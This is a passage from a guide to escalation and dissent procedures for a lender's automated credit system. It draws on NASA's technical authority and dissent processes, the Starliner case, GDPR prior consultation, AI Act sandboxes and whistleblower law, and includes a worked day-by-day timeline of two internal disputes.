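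Under NASA's governance handbook (NASA, 2020, last amended in December 2023), technical authorities have funding that the programme doesn't control. They give an independent view of risk, rule on requests for waivers and run the dissent process. They also have to give the engineering community's view, which may differ from their own. But the project manager remains responsible for a safe and successful mission. That edition had an expiry date of January 2025, so some details may have changed.

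The two lines are least separate at the lowest level, where the lead systems engineer represents technical authority on a project she also helps to build. NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, an older training document, allows this overlap under written conditions but keeps the principle that "an individual cannot grade his or her own work". A small lender will face the same problem, because the only person who understands the stop function may be the one who wrote it.

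**Waivers.** Everyone at NASA must comply with higher-level requirements unless formally granted relief. The organisation that set a requirement decides on requests for relief from it, unless it has delegated that power. Managers one level further up must hear about each request in good time and can overrule the decision. NASA prefers to deal with requests during project planning and keeps approved ones on file. Under NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a ruling by the technical authority on its own requirements binds the programme, which can accept it or take it to a higher level.

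The lender can copy most of this process for its own limits, such as its promise to answer contested refusals within three days. It can't use this process for Article 22, because nobody at the lender set that requirement.

**Formal dissent.** A NASA employee who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. The dissent must concern something important enough for higher management to review, and must rest on sound reasons. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* gives examples of remarks that fall short, including "The other alternative is better." The process has five main steps:

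1. The dissenter asks NASA to record the disagreement and resolve it as a formal dissent.
2. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, then their positions, reasons and recommendations.
3. They present these together to the next level of each line of authority involved.
4. A dissenter who is unhappy with the outcome, or with how managers handled it, can appeal level by level up to the Administrator.
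5. Anyone who overrules a lower authority or rejects a dissent during an appeal must explain why to the person who raised the issue and to those higher up.

Before anyone files a dissent, the technical authority should look for people who disagree and try to mediate. Once someone files one, it guides the dissenter through the process and makes sure the record is complete. The head of a NASA centre can ask for a faster hearing at any level. NASA prohibits retribution against dissenters.

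The joint statement of facts is probably the most useful part for the lender to copy. The lender's engineers and lawyers may agree on every number and disagree only about which decisions the law requires a person to review. NASA's handbook calls for a timely decision but sets no deadline for each level. The lender needs fixed deadlines because a regulator may also need months before launch.

### What reviews of NASA found

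An internal NASA review in 2018 suggests that staff still needed clearer directions more than ten years after the technical authority system began. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) kept independent funding and, after comments, dropped an earlier recommendation to narrow the scope of formal technical authority. NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo* (2018) then called for clarifying the roles and telling staff how to escalate a dissent.

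Escalation faced a harder test in 2024, when thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it brought two astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA had to decide whether they should return in it. NASA's investigators later found that the managers of the commercial crew programme and Boeing had conveyed throughout that they accepted the risk and were ready to undock. Technical authorities felt that the managers undervalued or ignored them, and more senior bodies had to intervene before teams did further analysis. In an extract that Roberto reproduces, one person asked investigators why anyone would bother to object when the man in charge had already chosen his direction.

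NASA eventually brought the capsule back empty. On the way down another thruster failed, leaving no spare to control that axis. Losing the remaining one would have killed any crew on board, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). The people who urged caution therefore had a strong case, but they needed help from their superiors to prevail, even though NASA had been training people to dissent for years.

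Some of the causes were mundane. The mission management meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them to avoid missing the decision on the crew's return. Some participants felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe when Boeing should have been proving it safe. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, argued that formally declaring a mishap early would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide. The lender can avoid this confusion by having its triggers start the procedure automatically and by stating on the first page of the file who decides and who bears the burden of proof.

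Overruling a dissent doesn't by itself show that the process failed. In April 2026 NASA flew four astronauts around the Moon with a heat shield nearly identical to one that had come back damaged from an uncrewed flight. Wattles (2026) reports in *Artemis II's return to Earth will test Orion's biggest flaw* that NASA altered the flight path and judged the risk acceptable. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the independent review team, called the heat shield "deviant" but thought NASA understood the problem. Charlie Camarda, another former astronaut and a heat shield expert, called the plan "crazy" and had spent months trying to get NASA's leaders to listen. A single flight can't show who was right, because even a flight with a one-in-twenty chance of disaster usually lands safely.

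Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) reports that the safety panel's annual report, published in February 2026, listed technical authority among NASA's most significant challenges. SpaceQ reports that budget cuts would leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960, and that the panel feared a loss of technical oversight as the agency bought more services from companies. A lender that buys its credit software has a similar weakness, because its independent reviewer can challenge only what she has the time and access to understand.

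Other US agencies have dissent channels. In *Stifling Dissent*, POGO, a group that investigates the federal government, distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from those that investigate it and reach a conclusion. The second kind exists mostly where the disputes are technical. POGO found few public examples of a channel changing a policy. Some successes may stay private, but the lender should still choose a procedure that ends in a decision.

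### Consulting regulators before launch

The lender may have to take a dispute outside the company. *Article 36 Prior consultation* (2016), part of the GDPR, requires a controller to consult the data protection authority if its impact assessment indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce it. In 2017 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities interpreted this as a risk that stays high after safeguards, although the literal wording describes the risk before any safeguards and would send almost every risky project to the authority. If the lender's assessment concludes that 920 uncorrected refusals a day are a high risk, the lender must consult the authority.

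According to *Article 36 prior consultation*, the lender submits its impact assessment, its safeguards, the data protection officer's contact details and anything else the authority requests. National law can also require prior authorisation for tasks in the public interest, such as social protection, so a welfare agency may have to get permission as well as consult the authority.

According to DATUREX's *Art. 36 GDPR Prior consultation*, if the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice and can extend this by six. It must announce an extension within a month of receiving the request, and it can pause the deadline while it waits for information. The longest wait is 14 weeks plus any time the lender takes to answer questions. Adding the 33 days for internal escalation gives 131 days, so a dispute that might reach the authority should start at least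 19 weeks before launch.

A controller that hears nothing from the authority by the deadline has not received approval. Under Recital 94 of the GDPR, the authority can still intervene later. The controller can then launch at its own risk, and its best protection is a record that it described the processing fully and answered every question. Sending a short letter to ask whether the authority still has concerns takes little effort.

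It is hard to tell how often companies use this procedure. In *The requests for prior consultation*, Osiej and Czarnecki asked the EU's data protection authorities how many requests they had received, but the survey covers only those that replied. A count of requests would also miss any company that avoided the procedure by rating its remaining risk as "medium".

In an AI regulatory sandbox, an authority supervises a provider as it develops and tests a system under an agreed plan. Article 57 of the AI Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. While negotiating the regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, member states also sought to delay the sandbox deadline until some point in 2027. As of December 2026, the lender should ask whether its national sandbox is accepting applications before planning a launch around it.

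A participant that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no fines under the AI Act for infringements in the sandbox. This protection extends to another law, such as the GDPR, only if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance. The participant must still compensate anyone it harms. If the lender launches in spring 2027, before the high-risk duties begin, protection under the AI Act alone would be worth little, so it should join mainly if the data protection authority takes part. Participants also receive an exit report, which market surveillance authorities must take into account favourably.

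Article 60 of the AI Act allows providers to test high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. Participants must give informed consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. If the authority doesn't respond to the test plan within 30 days, the plan is approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. Under Article 36 of the GDPR, a lack of response never counts as approval.

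**Financial regulators.** Some financial regulators also offer help before launch. In the UK, the FCA has run a sandbox since 2016 and in 2025 opened AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms try out AI systems with its support. The FCA can give a firm individual guidance or waive some of its own rules. It can't waive an Act of Parliament, and its advice doesn't bind the data protection regulator. The lender should ask its own supervisor whether it offers similar help, and get any answer in writing.

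### When two regulators disagree

Suppose the financial supervisor tells the lender to keep every refused application for five years, so that it can reopen decisions if a fault emerges, but the data protection authority wants it to delete them after six months. The lender can't resolve this conflict by following whichever regulator it prefers.

The lender should first check whether the two demands really conflict. The supervisor may only need enough data to rerun a decision, while the authority may mainly object to sales staff having access to old applications. Encrypted copies that only a small team can open, with a deletion date for each type of data, might satisfy both. The lender can send both regulators the same letter, setting out both positions and this proposal, and ask for a joint meeting.

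Regulators also have duties towards each other. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice held that a competition authority must consult and cooperate with the data protection authorities when it needs to interpret the GDPR, and can't depart from their decisions on the same conduct. If they don't reply within a reasonable time, the competition authority can continue its own investigation. The judgment concerned competition law, but it rests on a general duty of sincere cooperation, so a financial supervisor would have difficulty ignoring it.

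Data protection authorities from different countries can also disagree, for instance if the lender operates in both France and Spain. The authority where the lender has its main establishment normally leads, and the others can object to its draft decision. If the authorities can't agree, the European Data Protection Board decides by a two-thirds majority, normally within a month or two. This procedure resolves enforcement cases, so the lender can't use it to get a ruling before launch.

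If both demands stand and no design meets both, the lender should leave out the part of the product that creates the conflict until a regulator or court relaxes one of the demands.

### The lender's two disputes, day by day

In this example, the lender plans to launch on day 120.

| Day | Volume dispute | Speed dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The design document calls human review infeasible. A lawyer objects, citing Article 22. | |
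| 3 | Both sides agree on the figures, and that contested refusals need a person. | |
| 6 | The team leads want 66 reviewers, but the business side will pay for 40. The file goes up. | |
| 8 | | A drill takes half an hour because nobody answers the phone. A compliance officer objects. |
| 10 | | The lender lets the analyst halt the system alone. The team leads stop the clock for 60 new drills. |
| 13 | The department heads can't agree and send two options to the chief executive. | |
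| 20 | She funds 66 reviewers. The data protection officer advises that the risk is still high. | |
| 22 | The lender asks for prior consultation. | |
| 24 | | Every halt ends within the ten-minute hold. The team leads settle the dispute over payments. |
| 27 | | They can't agree on refusals, which the hold doesn't cover. The file goes up. |
| 34 | | The department heads accept the stopping time on one condition. |
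| 40–50 | The authority asks for test results and waits ten days for them. | |
| 110 | The authority advises a more visible link to a reviewer and monthly figures on contests. | |
| 120 | The lender launches at 1% of its planned volume. | The same launch includes the condition from day 34. |

The chief executive's choice on day 20 is easier than it seemed during the two weeks of argument. Employing 66 reviewers costs €15,840 a day, and employing 40 costs €9,600. With the same spare capacity, 40 reviewers can support only about 600,000 purchases a day. The lender earns €2 for each approved purchase, so choosing 40 reviewers would save €6,240 a day but lose €720,000 in income. The department heads missed this because the reviewers were paid from one budget and the income went into another.

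Once the impact assessment shows a high remaining risk, she can't skip the consultation, even if she disagrees with the data protection officer. The request goes in on day 22, the last day that leaves the full 14 weeks before launch. The lender then takes ten days to answer the authority's questions, which moves the authority's deadline to day 130. The lender launches on time only because the authority replies early.

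The 60 drills provide much better evidence than the original ten. If one halt in twenty ran longer than the hold, the chance of all 60 drills succeeding would be less than 5%. The drills should be spread over all shifts and unannounced, because an analyst who expects a drill will be unusually quick.

Refusals remain a problem because they take effect at once. If a fault made the software refuse everyone, it would refuse about 3,800 shoppers in 330 seconds, including about 3,400 it would normally have approved. A somewhat faster halt would still leave thousands of wrong refusals. The department heads therefore require a tool that finds and withdraws every refusal from a chosen period, and a message to the people affected within a day.

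### How escalation fails

Many disputes are settled outside the procedure. For example, someone asks a lawyer in the corridor whether sampling is enough, she says it should be fine, and the design document records that Legal has approved it. A year later, nobody knows which article she had in mind or how many refusals a day she assumed. Even when two colleagues settle a dispute in an hour, the lender should write a one-page record of the requirement, the numbers they used and both their names.

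Hyde and colleagues call disagreements that continue without resolution "churn". At Goddard, the most common form arises when a programme has accepted a risk and people still disagree strongly, but nobody files a formal dissent that would force a decision. In another form, someone threatens to file one and the threat alone delays the programme. A dissenter may also go through the whole process, lose, and keep arguing.

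A short filing deadline would deal with much of this. Anyone at the lender who raises an objection that could stop the launch would have two days to put it in writing. If they didn't, the project would continue. The 33-day limit restricts how long an objector can delay the project. Later objections about the same facts would go into the existing file, so nobody could restart the clock by getting a colleague to object.

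Managers can also abuse the schedule by keeping a launch always a few months away. According to The Space Review, the Starliner programme spent 41 months of the five years before its crewed flight within six months of a scheduled launch. Teams that close to launch always have a reason to postpone a difficult question until afterwards. The lender could require that any new launch date leave enough time to settle the open disputes.

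Reprisals are harder to prevent by procedure. A manager can comply with a ban on retribution and still leave an engineer who objected off the next project. The lender could have someone outside her department review the pay and assignments of everyone who files an objection, one year after they file it, and report to the board.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, 2019/1937, protects workers who report breaches of EU law in areas that include data protection, consumer protection and financial services. The worker needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Her report can concern a breach that hasn't happened yet but is very likely, so a report before launch can qualify. If the employer then dismisses or demotes her, it must prove that it had other, justified reasons. She can report to an authority without first using the company's own channel, but going to the press is protected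 only under narrower conditions.

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the same protection to reports of infringements of the Act. But until the high-risk duties start in December 2027, a worker at the lender would be more clearly protected if they reported a breach of the GDPR or consumer credit law.

An engineer who reports that the lender has no route to human intervention is reporting a breach. But the Directive may not protect an engineer who argues that 330 seconds is too slow, because she may only be disagreeing about how much risk is acceptable. The lender's own rule against reprisals should therefore cover any objection made in good faith, including a mistaken one.

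### What should reopen a settled dispute

A decision holds only for the conditions under which someone made it. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that AI providers change their models after release and that deployers change the data and instructions around them, so a regulator may inspect one system while a different one is running the following week. The lender should record, with each decision, which changes would reopen it:

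- **Higher volume.** Contested refusals average more than 2,376 a day over a week, which is all that 66 reviewers can handle. A weekly average prevents one busy day of sales from reopening the dispute.
- **A missed stopping-time test.** Any drill or real halt lasts longer than the hold.
- **Weaker review.** Reviewers catch fewer than 35 of the 50 planted errors in a month.
- **A changed system.** The vendor updates the model, or the lender redesigns the checkout or the link to a reviewer.
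- **A changed rule.** A court, regulator or legislature gives a new answer to the legal question, as could happen with Article 22.

The limit for planted errors has to allow for chance. If reviewers normally catch 80%, they will average 40 out of 50 but fall below 35 in about 3% of months by chance. If their true rate drops to 60%, they will fall below 35 in about 90% of months. A limit of 39 would detect a decline sooner but reopen the dispute in more than a quarter of ordinary months, and people would soon stop taking the limit seriously.

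Someone who lost the original argument can reopen it only with new evidence. The file goes back to the level that settled the dispute, with the same deadlines. By then the system is running, so each trigger also needs a temporary measure that takes effect at once. After a half-hour halt, for example, the hold could lengthen from ten minutes to thirty until new drills succeed. The lender would then be holding back about €1.9 million owed to shops at any moment instead of €625,000, which gives the business side a reason to fix the problem quickly.

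If the lender buys its software, it needs the vendor's cooperation for all of this. Bristows advises companies to sign contracts that let them suspend a system quickly and require the vendor to support the suspension. The lender should also require the vendor to announce model updates before they go live, because it can't reopen a decision over a change it doesn't know about.

The authority's advice from day 110 is also limited to the processing the lender described in its request. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to review its impact assessment at least when the risk changes. If the lender later moves from financing shoes to financing cars, it has to assess the risk again and may have to repeat the consultation.
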